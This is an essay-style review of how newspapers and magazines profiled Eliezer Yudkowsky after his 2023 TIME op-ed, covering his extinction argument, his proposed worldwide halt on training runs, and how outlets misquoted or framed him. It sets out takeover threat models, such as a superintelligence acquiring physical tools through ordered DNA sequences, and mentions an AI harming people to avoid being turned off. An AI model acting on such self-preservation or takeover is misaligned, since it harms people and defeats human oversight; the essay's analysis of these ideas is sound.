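# Press profiles of Eliezer Yudkowsky after his TIME op-ed, 2023–2024

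## Yudkowsky and the op-ed that brought reporters to him

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has warned since the early 2000s that a powerful enough artificial intelligence would probably kill everyone on Earth. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his op-ed "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He was then little known outside technology circles. Through the end of 2024, newspapers and magazines wrote about him as well as his argument. They portrayed him variously as a prophet, a crank and a "doomer", an often unwelcome label for people who expect AI to cause human extinction.

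In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit now in Berkeley, California, that was originally called the Singularity Institute. It came to focus on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI calls him a founding researcher of that field in its short biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and mentions his place on TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI. He had no degree. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for Scientific American's blog network before the op-ed and reported, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he never attended college. Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writings and considered it part of the charm. Many of those writings are about how to reason well, and a community known as the rationalists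 grew up around them on the website LessWrong.

Yudkowsky was well known inside the AI industry. Early in 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people in every area. DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quoted Altman as saying that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the laboratory DeepMind find funding, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman thought he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg took this for a jab, according to Bhaimiya's Business Insider report, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology for over*. It is hard to read it any other way, since Altman was thanking Yudkowsky for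 hastening the technology Yudkowsky feared.

### Why he expects everyone to die

His shortest public statement of the case is a six-minute TED talk from 2023, given without slides, which can be read in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The case starts from how engineers make modern AI. They run a huge array of numbers on examples and let a program repeatedly nudge the numbers toward better results until the system works, rather than writing rules for it to follow. They grow the system more than they design it, and they cannot tell from the numbers why it does what it does.

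Any goals the system has come from the same process. Developers can reward answers that people like and penalise answers they dislike. Yudkowsky claims that this produces good behaviour under conditions like those in training, but not a mind that wants nice things in general. He argues that conditions no longer resemble training once the system is smarter than the people grading it.

If such a process produced a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, it would not have to hate people to harm them. If it did not care about them, it could use their atoms for something else. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky imagined a system that starts with only an internet connection and gains physical tools by sending DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. He does not claim to know how the conflict would go. He compares it to playing against the chess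 program Stockfish. People can say that Stockfish will beat them but not how, because anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does.

Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on what happens after a mistake. He told the TED audience that alignment is not unsolvable in principle, and that he expected people could manage it with "unlimited time and unlimited retries". Scientists can ordinarily learn from a failure and try again. But he argued that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone who might have learned from it, so the method has to work the first time engineers apply it to a superintelligence, which would differ meaningfully from all the weaker systems they had practised on.

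Yudkowsky told Horgan that an AI could get far ahead of people by improving its own design. Each improvement would make the AI smarter and let it find a further one *k* times as large. If *k* stays above one for long enough, the gains compound into what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. If *k* is below one, the gains shrink until progress stalls. Yudkowsky treated this as a question of fact and argued for the explosion partly from chess, where returns on better hardware and software did not diminish after programs passed the human level. He also said that MIRI's worry would prove needless if there were no explosion, if the techniques engineers learn for controlling weaker AIs carried over to stronger ones, or if morality were such that any sufficiently advanced mind is inevitably nice. OpenAI was in effect betting on something like the second condition, since its declared plan,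 which Yudkowsky attacked in TIME, was to have a future AI do the alignment research.

Yudkowsky told his TED audience that to be worried, they need only expect that things will not go very well on the first critical try. Ordinary pessimism about new engineering is enough for that. His own forecast was starker. He wrote in TIME that if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, the death of everyone is "the obvious thing that would happen", and he said in the talk that if people actually try this, "we are all going to die". The forecast is right only if every step of his argument holds, and he did not have room in the talk or the op-ed to show that every step does. Several of the early news reports quoted the forecast.

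In another exchange, Horgan called belief in a coming machine superintelligence an escapist fantasy and asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people", and that this never works, because some people will be escapist whatever is true about computer science. By that reasoning, even an accurate profile of Yudkowsky provides almost no evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

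### What the op-ed asked for

Yudkowsky wrote the op-ed in response to an open letter published the same day, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted the laboratories to use that time to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, and said they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general. Bhaimiya reported 1,125 early signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By September the number had passed 30,000, and The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had failed to bring about a pause.

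Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected those who had signed, but that the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asking for too little. The letter referred to "human-competitive" intelligence, whereas he was worried about what comes after that. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first notion of AI to its present abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, so a six-month pause would change almost nothing if it took roughly thirty years.

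Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI models. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for this training, and to track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. International agreements would keep the training from moving to other countries. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. He was tempted to exempt AI systems built only for biology and biotechnology and not trained on internet text, but said he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

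This was a new remedy for him. When Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, he had suggested a research project on an island with lavishly paid researchers, and doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long. He was still not hopeful about laws in 2023, when he told the TED audience that he had no realistic plan and did not expect the ban to happen. The op-ed is best read as an account of what survival would require, written by someone who did not expect governments to do it.

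Later coverage kept returning to two sentences in the op-ed. In the one on airstrikes, he wrote that if "intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Because the target is a country outside the agreement, this goes beyond enforcing a treaty against its signatories.

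In the other, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should say openly in their diplomacy that stopping AI from wiping out humanity matters more to them than avoiding an all-out nuclear war, and that allies with nuclear weapons would be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. He did not propose that anyone launch a nuclear weapon, and within two days he was publishing clarifications to say so. But he did rank the two catastrophes, and a reader who skipped the second half of the sentence could easily conclude that he preferred nuclear war.

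### From a podcast to the briefing room

Yudkowsky had begun to attract attention before the op-ed. In February 2023 he appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, whose hosts Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman had planned a conversation about ChatGPT. He told them that ChatGPT was not smart enough to be dangerous, but that later AI would probably end humanity. They gave up on their agenda partway through, and Adams then recorded a preamble warning listeners to skip the episode if they were not ready for an existential crisis. The episode spread well beyond people interested in cryptocurrency, and the LessWrong users who posted *Full Transcript* said they did so because it had "gotten a lot of traction". In March, before the op-ed brought him to the attention of a wider public, Bloomberg called him an "AI Doomer".

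Writing in TIME brought Yudkowsky a much larger audience. Harlan Stewart (2024) wrote in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* that the op-ed was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and that it "prompted some concerned questioning at a White House press briefing". Stewart was on MIRI's communications staff, and by then the institute had made public communication and policy change its top priority, so it had reason to describe the reception favorably.

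According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News asked on Thursday 30 March whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to a "comprehensive process" and to a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from the previous October. Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter, after which Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated the answer about the process and thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising something "a little more serious", the arrest of an American journalist in Russia.

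Doocy had attributed the prediction that everyone would die to an unnamed expert, and had not mentioned TIME, airstrikes or nuclear risk. He had also tied the deaths to the lack of a pause, whereas Yudkowsky had tied them to the building of a superhumanly smart AI. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky, quoted the op-ed at greater length, and reported that the National Security Council had not commented after more than 24 hours. Asher's (2023) article for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, did not name Yudkowsky. It wrongly placed the briefing on Friday and described Jean-Pierre as responding to a letter from MIRI, which had written no letter.

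Other reporters wrote about the op-ed itself, starting with the airstrike. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, put it in the headline, which was reasonable because its readers run data centers. It also mistakenly reported that Yudkowsky had complained about OpenAI keeping the workings of its systems secret, when his complaint was that nobody, including OpenAI, understands those workings. Futurism called him one of the world's loudest AI critics and reported that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary". Those words are not in the op-ed, and they suggest sabotage or private violence, whereas he had written about treaties and the armed forces of states. Futurism still ended by conceding that someone who had given his life to the subject "may be worth a listen".

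VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, published two days after the op-ed, departed furthest from what Yudkowsky wrote. Its second paragraph claimed that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". He had written about accepting a risk of nuclear exchange, but had not proposed that threat. The headline is easier to defend because he did rank AI as the worse disaster, and VICE printed his sentence about nuclear war in full, so an attentive reader could check. The piece also raised a real objection, which holds even without the misquotation. Neither the United States nor China would let a strike on a data centre on its own soil pass without war, and nuclear weapons exist today while superintelligence does not. Yudkowsky had himself conceded the danger of war, and his only possible reply to the rest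 is that superintelligence is coming and would be worse.

VICE then described Yudkowsky himself, saying his "previous claim to fame" was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from an internet forum about a future AI that tortures everyone who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it on the forum. This history has no bearing on whether governments should track GPUs, but it suggests what sort of person might propose it, and later writers used similar material in the same way.

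### Reading the coverage

An article's frame is the role or story in which it casts its subject, and it shows in labels, comparisons and the choice of detail. A portrait based on an interview reports what its writer selected from Yudkowsky's remarks, so it is evidence about both of them. Articles that divide the AI debate into camps, or tell its history, can often be written without talking to him. They show where writers and editors placed him, and beside whom. His own replies show which descriptions he thought were false, but he could be wrong, so what he and the articles say has to be checked against the op-ed's text. None of these sources shows what readers came to believe. The op-ed's week at the top of TIME's website reflects only page views, and some of those visitors may have laughed at it, as people in the briefing room did.

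## Portraits based on interviews with him: TIME, Rolling Stone and The Guardian

Within a year of the op-ed, Rolling Stone, TIME and The Guardian each published a piece based on an interview with Yudkowsky. All three reported his forecast, but only Rolling Stone covered his reasons in depth, mainly by telling how he changed his mind as a young man.

### A madman or a prophet

In September 2023, Rolling Stone ran *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids* (Kushner, 2023), a feature that paired Yudkowsky with Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects computers to surpass people by 2045 and people to merge with them and live forever.

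The feature opens on a Zoom call, with Yudkowsky in Seattle wearing a grey polo shirt "and a cloak of despair". Kushner calls him "the leading pioneer of artificial intelligence who now believes we're doomed", a generous description of someone known for theory about making AI safe. Kushner then quotes Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI and comments that after such praise Yudkowsky's forecasts sound like "the stuff of a madman or a prophet", without deciding between the two. Kushner leaves out Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, so the tweet, which Bloomberg's reporter had taken as a jab, reads as simple praise.

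Kushner begins with how everyone would die. Yudkowsky told him that an AI could use "superbiology", perhaps making bacteria out of diamond that reproduce in the air using sunlight, spread across the world, hide in people's blood and kill everybody in the same second. Kushner calls this "some Black Mirror shit" and tells readers that Yudkowsky "writes Harry Potter fan fiction for fun". Kushner then says it is "not so crazy anymore", because OpenAI has released ChatGPT. That is a weak reason, since a good chatbot makes it more likely that someone will build a much smarter machine but has no bearing on whether diamond bacteria are possible.

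Kushner can hardly be blamed for using the diamond bacteria, since Yudkowsky chose the example himself. But Yudkowsky offered them as a "prototypical visualization" to replace the usual robot armies, while Kushner reported them as what the killer machines "will likely be". In his TED talk, Yudkowsky had declined to predict how AI would kill people. A reader who finds the bacteria absurd is objecting to an illustration that is not essential to the argument.

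Kushner mentions Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, as an oddity, much as VICE had mentioned Roko's Basilisk. But a 2025 profile carried by DT Next treats the book as one of the main ways his ideas spread. The profile's writer kept meeting employees of top AI companies who admitted, "somewhat sheepishly", that the book had inspired their choice of career.

Yudkowsky was portrayed as a crank even before the op-ed. Horgan had begun his interview by putting him among smart people who believe "preposterous" things, alongside Francis Collins, the geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. In Rolling Stone, Yudkowsky brings up the label himself, saying, "Everybody called me a crackpot." He adds that it is harder to call him one now that "the founder of Deep Learning is saying some of the same things", presumably meaning Geoffrey Hinton. *How We Chose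 the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) notes that Hinton had left Google that spring to speak about the dangers of AI. His warnings made it hard to dismiss the subject as a crank's concern, though someone can think AI is dangerous without thinking that everyone will die.

The prophet half of the phrase suits a feature full of religious language. In it, Kurzweil is the "chief evangelist of the coming Techno Rapture", his following is the "Church of Forever", and the last scene is a service in a German church where an AI avatar reads a sermon written by ChatGPT. The only hostile voice is the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He had once told Kushner that the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for the merger of people and machines, is a "particularly kooky" new religion, and that fanatics always expect the end of time in their own lifetimes. Lanier was talking about Kurzweil's ideas,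 but his criticism would apply equally to Yudkowsky, who would presumably answer it as he had answered Horgan's charge of escapism.

Kurzweil makes a poor opponent for Yudkowsky. Kushner asks whose vision is correct, but neither man addresses the other's argument. When Kushner presses him on the risks, Kurzweil describes an enemy that is smarter than you and "doesn't like you". Yudkowsky's argument requires only an AI that is indifferent to people, and Kurzweil doesn't address that. Kushner describes both men colourfully, not only the pessimist. *When Humans & Machines Merge* (Kushner, 2009) had introduced Kurzweil slumped at a desk among more than 300 cat statues, looking like a "slightly odd accountant".

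### How he changed his mind

Kushner better explains where Yudkowsky's view came from. When Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to bring AI about sooner. He wrote at the time that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", that he did not know whether it would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them.

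He told Kushner that he had believed a smart enough mind would be "smart enough to know what the right thing to do is", and so would not kill everyone. In 2001, when he was 21, he noticed "a tiny crack" in this belief. By 2003 he had abandoned it because he had concluded that "there's nothing making AI automatically moral".

Kushner does not say what the crack was, but it is easy to infer. The old belief treated knowing what is right as the same thing as wanting to do it. A machine could understand human morality, as a fact about humans, and still pursue a different goal. If so, greater intelligence will not give a machine good goals, and its builders must do that. Kushner illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is assigned to make as many paper clips as possible and uses human bodies as material. Yudkowsky, who at 21 had believed that every sufficiently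 advanced mind would inevitably be nice, had told Horgan that MIRI's worry would be needless if that were true.

His own writing supports the story. In the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalled saying as a teenager that people were dying for lack of superintelligence and that researchers should aim for 2005. He thought he still had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". According to TIME's author page, he has worked on aligning AGI since 2001, which matches when the change begins in Kushner's account.

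Kushner's description of the young Yudkowsky as a "Kurzweilian true believer" looks wrong, since Kushner himself traces Yudkowsky's interest in AI to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The description does make for a neater story, because the article presents Yudkowsky and Kurzweil as rivals. Horgan also assumed that Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil when they talked in 2008. He said that the interview went badly because of this, and decided that Yudkowsky was "no one's follower".

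The Rolling Stone feature thus includes much of the argument: AI is not moral by default, and an AI pursuing some other goal has no reason to spare us. Kushner leaves out the claim that engineers will get only one serious try, which Yudkowsky had also made in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of the ways he expected alignment to fail. Kushner instead writes that Yudkowsky's efforts have fallen short for a reason that is "the usual one: money". Yudkowsky did complain to him about the "tiny amount of money" spent on the problem. But more money would not allow a second attempt after everyone is dead, and a reader who thinks the problem is funding will wonder why Yudkowsky wants a ban rather than more funding.

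Kushner's account of the spring of 2023 also needs correcting. It dates the pause letter to 22 March and has Yudkowsky answer it "seven days later" in TIME. The op-ed did appear on 29 March, but the letter came out that same day. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a LessWrong post that quoted the op-ed at length when it was new, referred to "the letter that just came out". Most likely, 22 March was the date printed on the letter, not its release date. Two other problems matter more. Kushner says the signatories asked for a pause on "all AI development", which they had expressly said they were not doing, and that Yudkowsky found six months "ludicrous", when he had written that it would be better than nothing.

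### A place on TIME's list

TIME published its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI on 7 September 2023, three days after the date on Kushner's feature. Jacobs, the magazine's editor in chief, said the staff had spent months gathering nominations and had interviewed nearly everyone on the list. Yudkowsky's entry is five paragraphs long.

The TIME entry begins with a "poorly lit selfie" that Altman posted in February, showing him with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. TIME called Altman and Yudkowsky "the unlikely pair", since one ran the company behind GPT-4 and the other had warned for over two decades that such systems would probably kill everyone. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) includes all three, with Altman among its leaders and Grimes among its innovators. The picture places Yudkowsky inside the industry's social world, whereas Kushner described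 him as leading "the fringe". But nobody in the entry, including Altman, responds to him.

The entry calls Yudkowsky "controversial" and describes him as a decision theorist who attended neither high school nor college and who helped found the field of AI alignment. It says that alignment "aims to prevent Terminator-like scenarios". Yudkowsky had just told Rolling Stone that people should stop picturing the Terminator. The comparison is a cliché and also misleading, because the film's machines are at war with humanity, and readers who picture them will look for a motive that his argument does not require.

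TIME had published the op-ed, so it had an interest in Yudkowsky being seen as important. Both its entry on him and Jacobs's introduction mention that the op-ed came up at a White House briefing, but neither mentions the laughter there. The entry also softens the op-ed's airstrike passage. It describes the strikes as a response to violations of an agreement, but Yudkowsky had written about a country that never joined one.

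The entry contains almost none of his reasoning, and readers mainly come away with a number. TIME reported that he was slightly more optimistic now that people were worried, but "still believes there's a 99% chance that AI wipes out all of humanity". It did not quote him giving this figure or say what it was conditional on, which makes a large difference to what it means. If the 99% covers every possible future, he must be at least 99% sure that somebody will build an AI capable of wiping out humanity, and so nearly certain that his own campaign for a ban will fail. If it covers only futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence under present conditions, it is roughly what he wrote in the op-ed, and it leaves open how likely a ban is. He had told the TED audience that he did not expect a ban to happen, so he may have held something close to the first view.

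Yudkowsky told TIME that he kept talking to the press, and did so more often, because he had found an audience. Before the Bankless podcast, he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", using the image of a prophet for himself.

### "Death With Dignity"

TIME also reported that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat" the year before. According to the magazine, he announced on 1 April 2022 that MIRI was changing its mission to "Death With Dignity" and estimated the chances of human survival at 0%. The magazine added that this "was no April Fools' joke".

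TIME had some grounds for talking of defeat. Yudkowsky did publish such a post on LessWrong that day. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, that MIRI had not solved it either, and that people should therefore work on dying with slightly more dignity. He added that he was "trying a little less hard" himself.

The 0% makes sense only as a rounded number. It comes from Yudkowsky's remark that doubling our chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%". His definition of dignity, later in the post, also rules out a true zero. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. Raising *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds and so adds about one bit of dignity, though both figures round to 0%. If *p* were exactly zero, the logarithm would be undefined, doubling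 *p* would leave it at zero, and there would be no point in doing anything.

So Yudkowsky's post told people to keep improving the odds and not to pin their hopes on winning. He asked himself whether dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, and answered, "Don't be ridiculous." At least some readers understood him. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another LessWrong user summarised his advice as maximising the log odds of survival, and objected only that the slogan was too depressing to help anyone do it.

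The post ends with an imagined reader asking whether all this is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then says it is really a preview of what he might need to say later, then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI soon explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, that the title and the last answer were jokes but the pessimism was sincere. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its researchers did not all share his forecast. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them gave estimates ranging from 66% to 98% for the chance that AI would go badly wrong.

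TIME was therefore right that he meant the forecast and wrong that MIRI had adopted a new mission. As proof that he was serious, it cited MIRI's policy of not matching employees' contributions to retirement accounts. A spokesperson explained that AI would be so disruptive, "for worse or for better", that ordinary retirement planning was moot. This is weak evidence, because someone who expects AI to make everyone rich could give the same explanation.

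MIRI did change its priorities, but later and in a different direction, toward public communication and policy. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) attributed the change to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope that governments would agree to stop. TIME's outline, in which Yudkowsky despairs of the research and starts telling people not to build the technology, fits him fairly well in 2023, but it places the institute's change about two years too early.

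### Five years, or two

On 17 February 2024 The Guardian published a feature by Tom Lamont. Its headline began with Yudkowsky's estimate of how long humanity has left and introduced "the neo-luddites warning of an AI apocalypse". This account relies on two short items about the feature, TweakTown's *Experts warn how AI could destroy humankind in just two years* and HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024). According to TweakTown, Lamont set out to talk to as many AI doomsayers as possible and found Yudkowsky the most pessimistic of them. Neither item describes the feature's opening or mentions anyone who argued with him.

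Both items print Yudkowsky's estimate in full. If forced to give probabilities, he said, his feeling was that the timeline "looks more like five years than 50 years", and he added, "Could be two years, could be 10."

The timeline is Yudkowsky's guess at how long humanity has before AI destroys it. He said it was closer to five years than 50, and could be anywhere from two to ten. Whether humanity will survive is a separate question, and he told Lamont it had "a shred of a chance". TweakTown described the timeline as the wait for "a Terminator-like apocalypse or Matrix hellscape", so the Terminator is mentioned in all three portraits or in reports of them.

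The headlines kept less and less of this. The Guardian's preserved the comparison. HOLO's, which called him a "prominent doomer", reduced it to five years. TweakTown's headline used only the bottom of the range and attributed it to more than one person, turning his "could be two years" into "experts" warning of "just two years". The articles included the real quotation, but many people read only headlines. Two years from Lamont's feature ended in February 2026, so someone who remembers TweakTown's version will think the forecast has failed, though five years from the feature is early 2029 and ten is 2034.

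Yudkowsky had long been reluctant to give dates, which is presumably why he talked about being put to a wall. In the 2021 essay he wrote that "timing things is quite hard even when you think you are being clever", and advised people without inside knowledge to plan on getting no more than two years' warning. He did write that if the world ended through methods as inefficient as the current ones, it would probably be "before say 2040(???)" (the question marks are his). In December 2022 he tweeted that AGI might take surprisingly long, and that a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, around 2028. Lamont's figure is in line with that. Kushner put the end a good deal later, somewhere in "the next few decades", but the wording is Kushner's and may be only a loose paraphrase.

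These accounts include only a little of his reasoning. TweakTown reports that he asked people to imagine "an alien civilization that thinks a thousand times faster than us", housed in so many boxes that nobody could dismantle them all. This explains why people might lose a conflict with AI, but not why there would be one.

### The luddite frame

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because the machines threatened their wages and trade. People now use the word for anyone who resists new technology, and in that loose sense it fits Yudkowsky. He wants governments to stop AI rather than manage it and, as a last resort, to destroy the machines it runs on.

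It fits badly in other ways. Yudkowsky objects to one kind of computation, the large training run, and his complaint is not about wages or a way of life. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes a passage of the op-ed in which he is tempted to exempt biology AIs not trained "to the level where they start talking or planning". He was ready to give up that exemption, but a man hostile to technology in general would not have thought of it, or spent his youth trying to bring on the Singularity.

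"Luddite" is a reasonable word for how such a ban would feel to a company that lost its data centers, but it is misleading about Yudkowsky's reasons. It suggests that he dislikes what AI would do if it worked as intended, when he objects because he thinks it will not. According to MIRI's newsletter, he and his colleagues wanted the halt to last a very long time, but only "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

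## Articles that placed him in a camp or a history

Articles that sorted the AI debate into groups or told its history gave Yudkowsky much less room than the portraits did. He usually got a few sentences, and writers tended to leave out his reasons first. In Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published within two days of the op-ed, one of the two writers predicted that attempts to ban AI would do about as well as the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery.

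### Killer robots, safety and doom

Semafor divided worries about AI into five kinds: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. It called Yudkowsky an "AI safety evangelist" and placed him under killer robots. Two of that entry's three sentences are about science fiction. In the third, Semafor said chatbots' strange replies had put people like Yudkowsky "on high alert".

Yudkowsky's fear of AI did not come from an odd chatbot. He had been warning about AI for two decades, and on Bankless, only weeks before the op-ed, he had not treated ChatGPT as a danger. A better-behaved chatbot would therefore not reassure him.

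Each of Semafor's writers then added a view. The first saw no specific evidence that "self-aware computers" would take over, and wanted governments to fund research on keeping AI contained. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on self-awareness, but the demand for evidence is fair, since he was reasoning about systems that nobody had built. The second writer said the most extreme warnings came from a small group, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. According to this writer, the movement's wealthy donors believed catastrophe was avoidable if their own companies and nonprofits steered the technology. That may be true of some donors, but Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build it at all.

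The Washington Post published a more careful guide in April, which ITPro Today also ran as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). The Post sorted Silicon Valley into four camps and covered what each one argues, who is behind it and how much influence it has.

| Camp | Argument | Who is behind it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | AI must follow its programmers' intentions and not seek power | Donors close to effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy | Staff inside the top laboratories, and a network of research groups |
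| AGI Believers | Software as capable as a person is within reach and hugely valuable | OpenAI, DeepMind and rich technology investors | The heads of Microsoft and Google now discuss AGI |
| AI Doomers | A sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life | Yudkowsky, MIRI and its donors | Some insiders call him prescient; others find his theories out of date |
| AI Ethicists | AI already does harm, and talk of apocalypse exaggerates its abilities | Timnit Gebru and other researchers | Companies are laying off ethics teams, but policymakers listen |

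The Post opened by attributing a call for American airstrikes to Yudkowsky, and it named him as the leading voice of the doomers. It gave their argument one sentence, which stated only the conclusion. The entry on AI Safety included some of the reasoning behind it, such as the idea that an AI might harm people to avoid being turned off. That entry also included alignment, the field Yudkowsky helped to found. The Post acknowledged that the doomers and the AI Safety camp share many beliefs and use the same forums, so the main difference between them is how sure they are. A reader who looks only at the entry on the doomers learns very little about why Yudkowsky is sure.

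The Post reported more on his funding, including $1.6 million in early donations to MIRI from the investor Peter Thiel, who later distanced himself from the group's views. Open Philanthropy gave about $14.8 million in five grants from 2016 to 2020, and newer money came from cryptocurrency fortunes, including that of Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The Post had promised to decode the factions' "financial incentives", but it did not explain what any of these donors stood to gain from a worldwide ban.

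The guide includes one objection to his ideas, that they do not apply to modern machine learning, but the Post did not explain it. Presumably the critics meant that he developed much of his theory before engineers began training systems on huge quantities of text. The objection is serious and deserved more detail. The Post was otherwise even-handed about his influence, and named the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, as someone he had helped to persuade.

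Writers never agreed on how many camps there were. A guest essay in The New York Times in September 2023, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counted three. The format has lasted, and new reporters now learn it. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, adapted from a talk for incoming AI journalists, opens with the irony that the man most responsible for warning of extinction, presumably Yudkowsky, also helped to launch DeepMind. Justen works at a journalism center and discloses that its funder, the former Open Philanthropy, is "a major player in this story".

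### The founder of a scene

Other journalists wrote about the people around him. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023) appeared in Bloomberg Businessweek's issue of 13 March 2023, before the op-ed. It begins with Sonia Joseph, who first read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14 and loved it. The subtitle describes a web of "thinking, funding, living, zealotry—and alleged abuse".

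Huet summed up the feature in a Bloomberg newsletter, *The OpenAI CEO Disagrees With the Forecast That AI Will Kill Us*, mentioning "allegations of sexual abuse" and hints of a doomsday religion. The allegations concern the subculture, and in this summary Huet named no accused person and attributed no abuse to Yudkowsky. Such allegations are worth reporting whatever one thinks of AI, but they are evidence about how a community treated its members, not about what a superintelligence would do. A reader who meets the allegations and the forecast in one article could still easily trust the forecast less.

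Huet's newsletter recast the disagreement over AI as a feud between Yudkowsky and Altman. Huet thought Altman's tweet about the Nobel Peace Prize could be read as trolling, but was less certain of it than Business Insider's report implied. Yudkowsky said he could not know whether it was, and Altman declined to comment. Huet also wondered whether the quarrel was serious, since the two had posed for a selfie together. The feud is an entertaining way to introduce the subject, but how the two men get along has no bearing on whether engineers can control a machine smarter than they are.

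The New York Times treated Yudkowsky as a founder. It introduced him as a young writer who began warning in the early 2000s that AI could destroy humanity, and whose posts "spawned a community of believers", according to a passage a LessWrong user posted in June 2023 under the title *EY in the New York Times*. The word "believers" makes the community sound more united than it was, since even his colleagues at MIRI had given quite different odds of disaster.

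In December, the Times treated Yudkowsky as a historical figure. Moreno (2023), in *Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement*, listed 12 people, most of them executives and investors, and gave him three sentences. Moreno describes him as an "internet philosopher" who seeded much of the thinking around AI, a leader among people who worried that it could destroy humanity, and the host of a yearly conference funded by Thiel. Demis Hassabis met Thiel at that conference and won his backing for DeepMind. Moreno mentions neither the op-ed nor the ban. The entry also treats "effective altruists" as a later name for the rationalists, but these are two overlapping movements. The Post had correctly traced effective altruism to work on global poverty.

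The conference story is important, and it supports Altman's claim that Yudkowsky sped up what he feared. But someone who knew him only from this list would think of him as a man who once made a useful introduction.

Andrew Marantz's New Yorker feature of March 2024 focused on other people in Yudkowsky's circle. A blogger's summary, *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), describes a Berkeley "subculture" split between pessimists and "effective accelerationists", who think the worry is mass hysteria and want AI built quickly. It also covers the factions' slang and the few hundred people working full time to prevent a catastrophe, but doesn't mention Yudkowsky. *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Covarrubias, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the feature honest, balanced and "surprisingly good". Covarrubias reported that Paul Crowley, who appears in the feature, was less happy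 with it, mainly because Marantz had concentrated on the people rather than their ideas.

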